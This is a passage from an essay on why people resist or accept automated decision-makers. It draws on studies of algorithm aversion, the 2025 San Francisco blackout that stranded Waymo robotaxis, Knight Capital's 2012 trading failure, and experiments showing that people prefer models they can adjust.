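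Other experiments have found aversion. Antoniou cites work by David and Sade (2018) and by Niszczota and Kaszás (2020) in which women were more averse to robo-investment than men. Antoniou also cites Schaap and colleagues (2024), who found little aversion in finance. According to MIT Sloan, people readily choose AI over human experts to forecast stock trends. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the task. A client can think a program forecasts share prices well and still want a person to decide how much of her pension to put at risk.

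Antoniou offers a way to separate doubts about a machine's ability from plain dislike of it. In simplified form, the model is:

*aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)*

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as people get clearer evidence about the quality of the work itself. Good evidence should eliminate aversion that comes from doubts about ability, but aversion that comes from dislike should remain regardless.

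To test this, Antoniou asked 349 people in the UK in March 2025 to judge whether answers to economics questions were correct, and paid them 50p for each right judgement. Some participants thought economists had written the answers, some thought AI chatbots had, and some knew nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers. Half the participants judged answers to questions with a clear mathematical solution, and the other half judged answers to questions of policy or opinion. Participants did not significantly favour the answers they attributed to humans in either case.

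The experiment could have missed a modest preference. On the mathematical questions, the test for equal treatment allowed acceptance rates to differ by up to 15 percentage points. On the opinion questions, Antoniou found no significant difference, but the groups had fewer than 70 people each. Marking a chatbot's answer as correct is also very different from letting a program invest one's savings.

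### When aversion appears

In a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of 440 results from 76,142 participants, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a mild average preference for humans over AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than one to an AI about 56 times in 100. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), another meta-analysis, also found a small reluctance to accept AI, and that reluctance has been decreasing.

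That average combines opposite reactions. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Qin, Chen and colleagues, analysed 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. For example, people prefer AI for sales forecasts but a human for skin cancer diagnosis, even though AI diagnoses it at least as well, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

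Those two conditions suggest different obstacles in driving and investing. A taxi ride needs little personal treatment, so most of the reluctance to use a driverless taxi should come from the belief that humans drive better, and should fade if that belief changes. Many savers may already think that a computer forecasts prices better than a person, but consider their own circumstances too particular for a standard portfolio. Better returns alone would not remove that objection. These predictions go beyond the data. Coders rated each task for AI's perceived capability and the need for personal treatment, and the participants in the original studies may have seen some tasks differently.

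A still newer meta-analysis, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), covers 1,191 results from customer service. It examines how customers perceive qualities such as warmth and competence, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether they would let a machine drive. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general preference for them. People sometimes reject useful systems and sometimes rely too much on poor ones, in which case they miss errors that an override could have caught.

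Aversion also depends on whether people must act on the advice. The meta-analysis in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people deciding whether to follow advice generally preferred it from a human, while people who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference. This may be one reason Antoniou's participants, who only judged answers, showed no aversion. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. An experiment in *When it really matters* (2026) found that people were less willing to use a clearly better algorithm when the decision was especially important.

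If people are more averse to automation when they have to act, polls about comfort could understate how many would refuse a driverless ride. But Waymo's appeal has grown even as its image has worsened, which suggests the opposite. People may try a short taxi ride despite doubts because it seems like a small commitment, whereas handing over a retirement account is a much larger one.

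## The fear of breakdown

The statistical model in the admissions experiments was often wrong, but it never stopped working. Londoners who worry about robotaxis seem to fear breakdowns rather than routine errors, since their two most common concerns in YouGov's poll were unexpected situations and technical failure.

An *ordinary error* is a wrong decision by a system that is working normally, such as a car's decision to brake for a plastic bag. A *breakdown* occurs when the system stops, acts on corrupted input, or encounters conditions it wasn't designed for.

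According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, at least 100 of the Chinese company's robotaxis reportedly stopped in traffic in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, some on elevated roads. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger describes an on-screen message promising staff within about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed an SOS button, and an agent said the network had failed. The passenger then opened the door and walked away. Police suspected a system fault, but Baidu had not published the cause by September.

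In October 2011, the American broker Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million because of corrupted input. Staff had run a weekend disaster drill with test data, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using those data to quote prices automatically, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In November 2026, Waymo stopped its San Francisco service after its cars met unfamiliar conditions. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

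The boundary between a breakdown and an ordinary error is blurry, because a car that stops at a flood has also made a decision, possibly a wrong one. But ordinary errors tend to happen at different times and places, while the cause of a breakdown can affect every machine that shares the same software, network or weather. A *correlated failure* is one fault that makes many machines or decisions go wrong together.

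### Why a good average does not settle the matter

In March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on a power cut that had left Waymo cars stuck at junctions. The company's Michael Magee began by saying that its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. That is a strong reason to prefer the cars for an ordinary trip, but it has little bearing on power cuts. Waymo's more than 100 million driverless miles had tested the cars on pedestrians and junctions over and over, whereas a city-wide power cut is a single test of the whole fleet, however many cars are in it.

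Even after a long clean record, the risk of a rare failure may still be substantial. If a fleet goes ten years without one, the yearly chance could still be as high as 26 percent, because a fleet with that risk would go ten years without a failure about one time in twenty.

Suppose two robo-advisers each have 1,000 clients with $100,000 apiece. One, Leaky, makes small trading mistakes that cost every client $100 a year. The other, Brittle, makes no small mistakes, but each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that empties every account.

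| | Leaky | Brittle |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss in a typical year | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Total loss in the worst year | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a loss | None | 99% |

A client who cares about the worst case can reasonably prefer Leaky, even though anyone comparing ten-year records would almost certainly pick Brittle. For the same reason, homeowners pay more for fire insurance than fires cost them on average. Losing all of one's savings is much more than a thousand times as bad as losing $100. Economists often assume that doubling a person's wealth is worth the same to her however much she has. On that assumption, a client with $10,000 outside the account should accept a certain loss of up to about $260 a year to avoid Brittle's risk, but she should switch to Brittle if Leaky cost her $300 a year.

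If Brittle's faults struck accounts separately, on average one client a year would lose everything. Each client's own risk would be the same as before, but the other 999 could repay the unlucky one for about $100 each, which they can't do if every account is empty. Correlation therefore matters most to whoever has to deal with the aftermath, such as an insurer or a fire department. A passenger could reasonably accept the risk of riding in a robotaxi even if the city's emergency planners worry about many of them failing at once.

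None of this is yet a reason to prefer a human manager. A human manager can also lose everything, although a thousand separate managers are less likely to all do so on the same day. The cautious client could also reduce her worst possible loss without human override by splitting her savings between two firms with unrelated software.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation from the company's remote assistance staff that it is safe to cross, and it waits until somebody answers.

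In its timeline for the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation surged and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 percent of them the car then drove on by itself. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays, so the total overstates the trouble with dark signals. Stops that involved dark signals could be alarming. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars halted in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

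The city's account starts earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, reports that the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to spend time moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Later a stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. City staff found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

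Passengers could get out of the cars but could not drive them. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty, there would have been one for every 12 cars in the blackout area, not counting cars in other cities. On a normal day a ratio like that can work, because cars need help at different times. But if staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, then after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the newest faces a five-minute wait. More skilled assistants would shorten the line only if they were also faster.

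Firefighters could also intervene, but slowly. They first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If staff cannot move the car remotely, the company may let the firefighters drive it. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says somebody had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

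A driver in each car would almost certainly have helped, although human drivers were also stuck in the gridlock and officials were advising residents to stay home. The cars already had a form of human override, in which remote staff decided case by case, but the staff could not keep up with the requests. Waymo had added the confirmation checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". After the breakdown, it created an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. Consulting humans less is sensible at most dark junctions, but it removes a check at the few where crossing would be a mistake.

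More staff would not have solved every problem. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Somebody may have had to free them in the right order, which is hard if staff handle each car separately. Flat batteries are even harder to fix remotely. Idling Waymos ran out of charge in the Fourth of July gridlock of 2026 and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for new standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

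### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital's staff could stop its automated trading system, but they did so too late. In 2012 the firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.

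In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could not register that they were complete. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million.

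Knight's staff had several chances to catch the error. From 8:01 that morning, the firm's system sent them 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read messages of that type. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders.

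The engineers then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made Power Peg start on those as well.

If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved about $400 million, while doing so on a false alarm would only have delayed some orders. But the SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic cut-off could have acted faster than any person, and Knight already had one for some of one trading group's strategies. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

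Knight and Waymo had both seen smaller versions of the problem. After the loss from test data in 2011, Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. One afternoon in June 2025, San Francisco emergency dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

### Dread and betrayal

Nobody was hurt in Wuhan, yet Baidu's service there stayed shut for about four months. Human-driven cars presumably break down in a city that size every day, and the roads stay open. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) offers an explanation for such differences. People's judgements of hazards vary mainly along two dimensions. One is *dread*, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to harm many people at once. The other is *unfamiliarity*, which is high for hazards that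 are new, hard to observe and poorly understood.

Slovic reports that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths, but the public's also reflected other factors. Slovic also argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system alarms people because they take it as a sign of worse to come.

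A stalled robotaxi fleet scores fairly high on both dimensions. Some of the resulting dread is reasonable, since an expected yearly loss doesn't show whether a hazard can harm many people at once. Unfamiliarity is a good reason for caution while engineers are still learning how a system fails, but a weaker one after that. The sense of control is a less reliable guide, because a passenger may dread a ride less after being shown a stop button, even if pressing it would leave the car on a railway crossing.

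People also react strongly when something meant to protect them causes harm. In *Betrayal aversion* (2003), Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose from pairs of airbags, smoke alarms or vaccines. Most preferred the option with the higher overall risk if the safer one carried a 0.01 percent chance of causing the harm it was supposed to prevent. When an equal risk came from another source instead, most preferred the safer option.

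A car company that advertises its software as safer than a human driver invites a feeling of betrayal when the software fails. Suppose human drivers would kill ten people on some stretch of road, and automated cars would kill five, one of them through a software error that no human would make. A person averse to betrayal might choose the human drivers. That choice is hard to defend as caution, because five more people would die. Anger can still be useful after a crash if it pushes the company to find the error.

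People can feel betrayed by other people as well as by machines. Koehler and Gershoff also found that people wanted harsher punishment for a crime when the offender had a duty to protect the victim. A fund manager who steals from clients would presumably provoke the same anger as a program that loses their money.

### Grave and trivial decisions

If people fear breakdown, they should be most reluctant to use a machine where a failure would be worst. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 143 students at a university in Wolfsburg, Germany. Each student played a business owner who chose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide a service. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of six services. Failure would be grave in three of them (driving passengers, reading MRI scans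 and assessing criminal case files) and trivial in the other three (matching couples for dates, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather).

The algorithm always had a 70 percent chance of success and the human experts a 60 percent chance, and the students knew this. They received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service they chose succeeded. They determined this by drawing a card from a pack of ten, which had seven winning cards for the algorithm or six for the humans. Choosing the humans therefore cost a student 40 cents on average.

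In the trivial cases, 51 of 72 students (71 percent) chose the algorithm. In the grave cases, 36 of 71 (51 percent) did. In the driving case, 13 of 25 chose it, although 42 percent of all the students were studying vehicle technology. The researchers had expected more students to choose the algorithm in the grave cases, on the theory that people think harder about important decisions. They called their earlier working paper on the experiment *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (2021) because people avoided the algorithm most often where avoiding it could do the most damage.

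With so few students, the true gap between grave and trivial cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points. Other evidence is mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite a study by Renier and colleagues in which the seriousness of an algorithm's error made no difference, although that study did not pay participants for choosing well.

Fear of a rare disaster cannot justify the students' choice if only their own pay is considered. With either option, the worst result was a losing card and no bonus, and the algorithm made that less likely. But the students were instructed to judge the gravity of the situation from the customers' point of view before they chose, and they were not told what a failed drive would involve. A student who pictured the human driver arriving late and the driverless car hitting a wall had a reason to pay the 40 cents. The experiment would be more informative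 if participants were told how bad each kind of failure was, as in the example of Leaky and Brittle.

### Must a human be able to step in?

People often argue that machines can break, so a human must be able to step in. The conclusion needs more support than that. Written out, the argument is:

1. Machines sometimes break down.
2. A breakdown does serious harm unless somebody intervenes.
3. A person will notice in time and have the means to act.
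4. That person will know better than the machine what to do.
5. The power to intervene will not do more harm on ordinary days than it prevents in breakdowns.

The first premise is clearly true, and a good average record does not weaken it. The second depends on what the machine does without human intervention. Knight's router would have kept losing money if no one had stopped it. A car that can reach a safe stop out of traffic may not need a person to step in, but many of Waymo's cars stopped where they blocked traffic.

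Noticing a breakdown in time is hard. Knight's staff failed to do so even though they had received warning e-mails for an hour and a half before the market opened and were watching the right account as the loss grew. A driver may have only seconds. When many systems fail together, people most need to notice in time but are least likely to, because a company hires enough staff for scattered problems. The breakdown can also damage the tools people use to understand it, as when Knight's monitoring screen fell behind.

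Whether the person knows better depends on what the override requires them to do. Knight's senior staff could see that something was badly wrong, which was enough to justify disconnecting the router. The engineers did not know what was wrong, and their repair multiplied the fault. At a dark junction in San Francisco, almost any licensed driver would have known not to sit and wait. But the stop button that would have saved Knight would have been useless there, because the cars had already stopped and needed somebody to move them.

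The last premise can fail even if all the others hold. Suppose Brittle gives each client a button that sells everything, and a client would press it in time in half of all breakdowns. That reduces her expected loss by $50 a year. If she also panics once every ten years and loses $1,000 each time by selling needlessly, the button costs her $100 a year, so on average she is better off without it. But she was willing to pay about $260 a year to eliminate her risk of ruin, so halving that risk is worth about $130 a year to her, and she can reasonably keep the button. If she panics every five years, she should give it up, because it then costs her $200 a year.

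## Wanting control even when the machine does better

The client who kept Brittle's sell button wanted control as a means of protecting herself against ruin, and she expected to be better off with the button. People can also want control as an end in itself, because they want to make a choice themselves even if someone or something else would choose better.

Suppose a robo-adviser offers two accounts at the same fee. They are identical except that one has a button for cancelling any trade the algorithm proposes. The firm's records show that the button leaves clients $50 a year poorer on average, because most of the trades they cancel would have paid. A client reads the records and accepts that she would be no exception. The $50 already counts the rare breakdowns in which the button helps, and the button does not reduce her worst possible loss. She also knows that she would sometimes press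 it. (If she could trust herself never to, the button would cost her nothing.)

If she chooses the account with the button, she wants control as an end and not only as a means, and the largest yearly loss she would accept to have it is the price she puts on control. Real choices seldom separate the two motives this clearly, since most people who ask for an override think they would use it well.

### A small say over a forecast

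Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey followed their 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion with *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), which tested whether people who reject a fixed model would accept one they could change. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to forecast how the students had ranked on a national maths test. They knew that a statistical model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if their average error was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for every further 5 percentiles.

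One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, and only 32 percent chose the model. In a second group, anyone who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 percent chose it. In a third, they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own, and 73 percent chose it. A fourth group didn't have to choose. They saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

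All three groups with some influence made smaller errors and earned more than the group with none, because they relied more on the model, not because they were better at forecasting. Even people who could ignore the model completely stayed within about 8 percentiles of its forecasts on average, while people who forecast without seeing it were almost 19 percentiles away.

None of this yet shows that anyone wanted control for its own sake, because a participant who thinks she can spot the model's mistakes has a good reason to prefer a version she can correct. The second experiment gives stronger evidence because it shrank the permitted correction until it was nearly useless. Among 816 people recruited online, 47 percent chose the model when they could not change it, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent for up to 5, and 68 percent for up to 2.

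Adjusting forecasts by up to 2 percentiles could hardly have improved anybody's pay. Even if a participant had moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction, the model's usual error of 17.5 would have fallen only to 15.5, and any average error between 15 and 20 earned the same 20 cents. The adjustment could change the bonus only if the model's error for those students was just above a cut-off. Participants who were allowed this adjustment moved forecasts by an average of only 1.3 percentiles.

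Participants probably didn't do this arithmetic, so some may have thought that even a small correction would help. The size of the correction may also have mattered more than claimed. With about 200 people in each group, the true gap between the widest and narrowest limits could be as large as 12 percentage points, though that is still less than the 21 points between the narrowest limit and no control at all.

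In the third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to a method for making ten forecasts. Half had to accept a model's forecasts unchanged, while the others could adjust them, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. The people who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with their method but only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and the difference in confidence could have been due to chance. If they had liked adjusting only because they expected better forecasts, both ratings should have risen together. This is the best evidence in the article that people valued control apart from its results. Being able to adjust the forecasts did not improve the results, and people who adjusted freely made larger errors than people who could not adjust, but lost only about a cent of a 19-cent bonus.

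Everyone then learned how they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who left the model alone, at 18.2. Those who chose to adjust freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied only on themselves were off by 24.5. Some of these gaps may reflect differences between the people who chose each method.

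People who had been able to make adjustments in the first round were also more willing to give up control in the second. Thirty percent of them chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had started without any control. Perhaps those who could make changes had learned how little they added. The other group made no forecasts in the first round, so they had no chance to find out how hard forecasting was.

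People also wanted a say when the forecasts came from another person. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46 to 69 percent. When the forecasts came from an earlier participant instead, it raised the share who chose them from 21 to 41 percent. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be reluctance to hand a decision to anyone.

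### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have found the same effect with different tasks. In a preregistered study, Bohlen and colleagues had 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021), Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues had 157 students in Wolfsburg forecast the price of an invented share. An early draft by Dietvorst and colleagues also includes a 1,040-person experiment on airline passengers that is not among the three in the published article.

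| Experiment | Forecasts of | Chose the model when it was fixed | Chose the model when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Maths ranks | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Maths ranks | 47% | 68–71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, draft | States' airline passengers | 47% | 75% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Share prices | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% |

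The results agree closely, with an increase of 21 to 28 points in every experiment except the first laboratory one. But all five experiments lasted a single session and paid only a few dollars or euros, and the participants did not forecast for a living.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that people reject a fixed model because they cannot see how it works. They showed half the participants graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the forecast. The model was chosen by 64 percent of those who saw the graphs and 60 percent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Briefly showing people graphs is a weak test of whether understanding the model matters, but it had much less effect on their choice than letting them change the forecast.

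In the share-price experiment, a third group could change the computer's method but not its forecasts. They chose beforehand how much weight it should give to market sentiment, much as a robo-adviser's client picks a risk setting and then leaves the trades alone. Fifty-eight percent of this group chose the computer, compared with 44 percent of those with no influence. The increase was not statistically significant, so Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over results. But with about 50 students in each group, 58 percent is also not reliably different from the 69 percent among those who could change the forecasts. The experiment therefore leaves open whether adjusting the method beforehand works as well as adjusting the forecasts afterwards.

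Letting people adjust a model's forecasts leads more of them to use it, but their changes make the forecasts slightly less accurate, so the overall result depends on which effect is larger. In the share-price experiment, the computer's unaltered forecasts were off by €13.40 on average, the adjusted ones by €13.52, and those of students who relied on themselves by €18.28. Since 25 percentage points more students used the computer when they could adjust it, their changes could have added about €1.75 to its error before the whole group was worse off, but they added only 12 cents.

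When people can make larger changes to a model's forecasts, their changes can cancel the accuracy gained from more people using the model. In the airline experiment, people who could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with anything they liked chose the model 77 percent of the time, yet as a group they were no more accurate than people who could not change its forecasts.

The gain also disappears if people would have used the machine anyway. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland to choose between a model's forecast and an equally accurate one from another person. When participants had to accept the forecast unchanged, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 points, which could not improve accuracy because the other person's forecast was just as good. That left only the harm from the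 adjustments, and the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Similarly, a steering wheel is not needed to get people into robotaxis if they want manual control but already ride without it.

Participants who could adjust were also more confident in their forecasts (48 points out of 100, compared with 41), though the forecasts were worse. This is a mild case of the *illusion of control*, the belief that one's actions improve a result more than they do.

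### What people pay to keep control

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to measure how much people value control. Participants chose whether to bet that they would answer one question correctly or that a partner would answer another correctly. They separately estimated the chance of each. If they had cared only about money, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the decisions, but they did so in 64.9 percent.

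Suppose a participant thinks she has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly and her partner has a 66 percent chance, and a correct answer pays $20. Betting on herself is worth $12 on average and betting on her partner is worth $13.20, so she gives up 9 percent of her expected winnings if she bets on herself. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent to bet on themselves.

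This comes closer to the account with the cancel button than the forecasting experiments do, because the calculation takes each person's beliefs as given, including any overconfidence. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* separates overconfidence from a taste for control. Participants bet on themselves 20 percent more often than people with accurate beliefs and an interest only in money would have. Overconfidence explained some of that excess, but only a taste for control could explain 34 percent of it. People may have understated their chances out of modesty, though, in which case some bets made out of confidence would be mistaken for a taste for control. The partner was also a person, and the premium might have been larger or smaller with a machine.

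Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the intrinsic value of decision rights, meaning what the right to decide is worth to people beyond what it earns them. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites their work alongside that of Owens and colleagues as evidence that people keep control even when it costs them money. It also suggests a more specific motive, a wish to be an author of the outcome. This would explain why being able to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles was almost as good as being able to adjust it by 10, since even a tiny change makes the forecast partly the person's own, though it gives them very little power over it.

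Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) found in a large online sample that people value choosing for its own sake, but that the strength of this preference varies widely. An average premium of 10 percent could mean that everyone would pay a little, or that a minority would pay a lot and the rest nothing. A firm that designs an account for the average client might therefore suit very few of its clients.

In the share-price experiment, 56 percent of the students who could not influence the computer backed their own forecasts. This cost them about €1 of the €6 that the computer would have earned them. That 17 percent loss is, on a rough comparison, slightly more than the premium in the quiz. Some of these students probably overrated their forecasting, but the researchers didn't ask them how accurate they expected to be.

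### Drivers who think they are better than average

There is plenty of evidence that drivers are overconfident. Most people rate themselves above average at many tasks, which psychologists call the *better-than-average effect*. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) examined whether this effect raises how much safety people demand from self-driving cars.

A first survey asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent. High answers can be correct, because crashes are unevenly distributed and many drivers are safer than the average. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven. If all ten drove like the nine, half the crashes would disappear, so nine out of ten drivers could truthfully say so. A second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of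 drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 percent, which uneven crash rates can't explain, since only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver.

In the first survey, only 11 percent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10 percent of the average driver's accidents. Shariff and colleagues contrast this with an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are that safe, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

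In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from the car. This fits the idea that people want control as a means to an end, because a very safe driver has little to gain from a machine that is only a bit safer than average. But people answered both questions on a slider from 0 to 100, and some may tend to give high answers whatever the question.

In the third study, Shariff and colleagues tested the link directly by telling half of 1,925 participants about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples. Those participants' average rating of their own driving fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less of a human driver for a ride-sharing service, but not detectably less of a self-driving car. Unless the lesson changed what people were willing to say about their driving more than what they believed,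 overconfidence may not be the main reason people demand so much of machines. YouGov also found that Americans preferred a human driver to a driverless car almost as often when the human was an average person, which supports the same conclusion.

A wish for control doesn't explain the demands very well either. Participants in the third study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers on average, but accepted a human driver safer than 68 percent. In both cases they would have been passengers with no access to the wheel. Passengers can ask a human driver to slow down, which gives them a little control, but unease about the machine itself probably accounts for much of the 11-point difference.

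All these people were describing hypothetical rides, so their answers may not match what they would do. If Waymo's figure of 88 percent fewer serious crashes is right, its cars already meet standards that seemed extreme when Shariff and colleagues ran their surveys. Most Americans still think an average human driver is safer, so many of them have not heard that figure or do not believe it.

### The lift without an operator

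People often cite the automatic lift, or elevator, as proof that a little control is enough to make people trust a machine. Lifts that passengers could work by push-button existed by the 1890s, but large office buildings kept human operators for another half-century. In the usual telling, people were afraid to ride without an operator until manufacturers added a stop button, a telephone and sometimes a soothing recorded voice.

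This is weak evidence about control. The buttons and telephones arrived along with better doors, more accurate stopping at floors, and advertising. Building owners also wanted to get rid of operators because their wages were a large expense and their strike in New York in September 1945 had left office towers almost unusable. Once the operator had gone, a clerk on the twentieth floor could take the automatic lift or the stairs, so her taking the lift is little evidence of whether the stop button reassured her. There was no comparison group of similar buildings without stop buttons.

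In newer American lifts, the stop switch is usually behind a lock, and people ride them without worrying. If the button ever mattered to passengers, it mattered when lifts without operators were new, and people no longer needed it once they were used to them. Robotaxi companies might hope that their passengers will also stop wanting a way to intervene. But people who worked in tall buildings rode a lift several times a day, whereas few Americans have ever been in a driverless car.

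The lift's stop button and telephone gave passengers more than token control, since the button stopped the lift and the telephone reached somebody who could send help. A lift is also easy to stop, because it hangs in a shaft with no traffic behind it. Being able to call for help reassures people for long only if help comes. The stalled robotaxi in Wuhan had an SOS button, much like the lift's telephone, but the agent who answered could only report the network failure.

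### Real buttons and fake ones

Participants in the forecasting experiments had small but real control over the model's forecasts. They were not tricked into accepting the model, since they knew exactly how far they could move its forecasts and had to type out a sentence describing the rule before they started.

Because users' adjustments can make forecasts worse, Gubaydullina and colleagues propose that researchers test whether giving users "the illusion of having control" would be enough. In a product, that would be deceptive and imprudent. Clients who discovered that their risk slider did nothing would have good reason to feel betrayed and leave. A fake stop button in a car would be worse, because someone may need to stop the car.

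Even when people have real control, they can overestimate how much it helps them. The participants who grew more confident as their forecasts got worse were able to make real adjustments but overvalued them. A firm can correct this by telling clients each year how much their changes earned or cost them.

A robo-adviser could also openly limit how much clients lose by making their own choices. Suppose it lets a client with $100,000 manage $5,000 of it herself. If her choices do 3 percentage points worse than the algorithm's in a typical year, she earns $150 less than she would have, compared with $3,000 less if she managed the whole account equally badly. She isn't deceived, because she knows which part she controls and what that control costs her.

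Sele and Chugunova's participants overwhelmingly wanted a human to monitor important automated decisions. The researchers could not tell whether participants were unaware that human changes reduced accuracy, or knew and accepted the loss in exchange for control. A simple follow-up would be to tell half the participants about the loss of accuracy before they choose. If those participants no longer wanted to adjust the decisions, it would mean that people had wanted control because they mistakenly thought it improved accuracy.

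### Does a wish for control need a reason?

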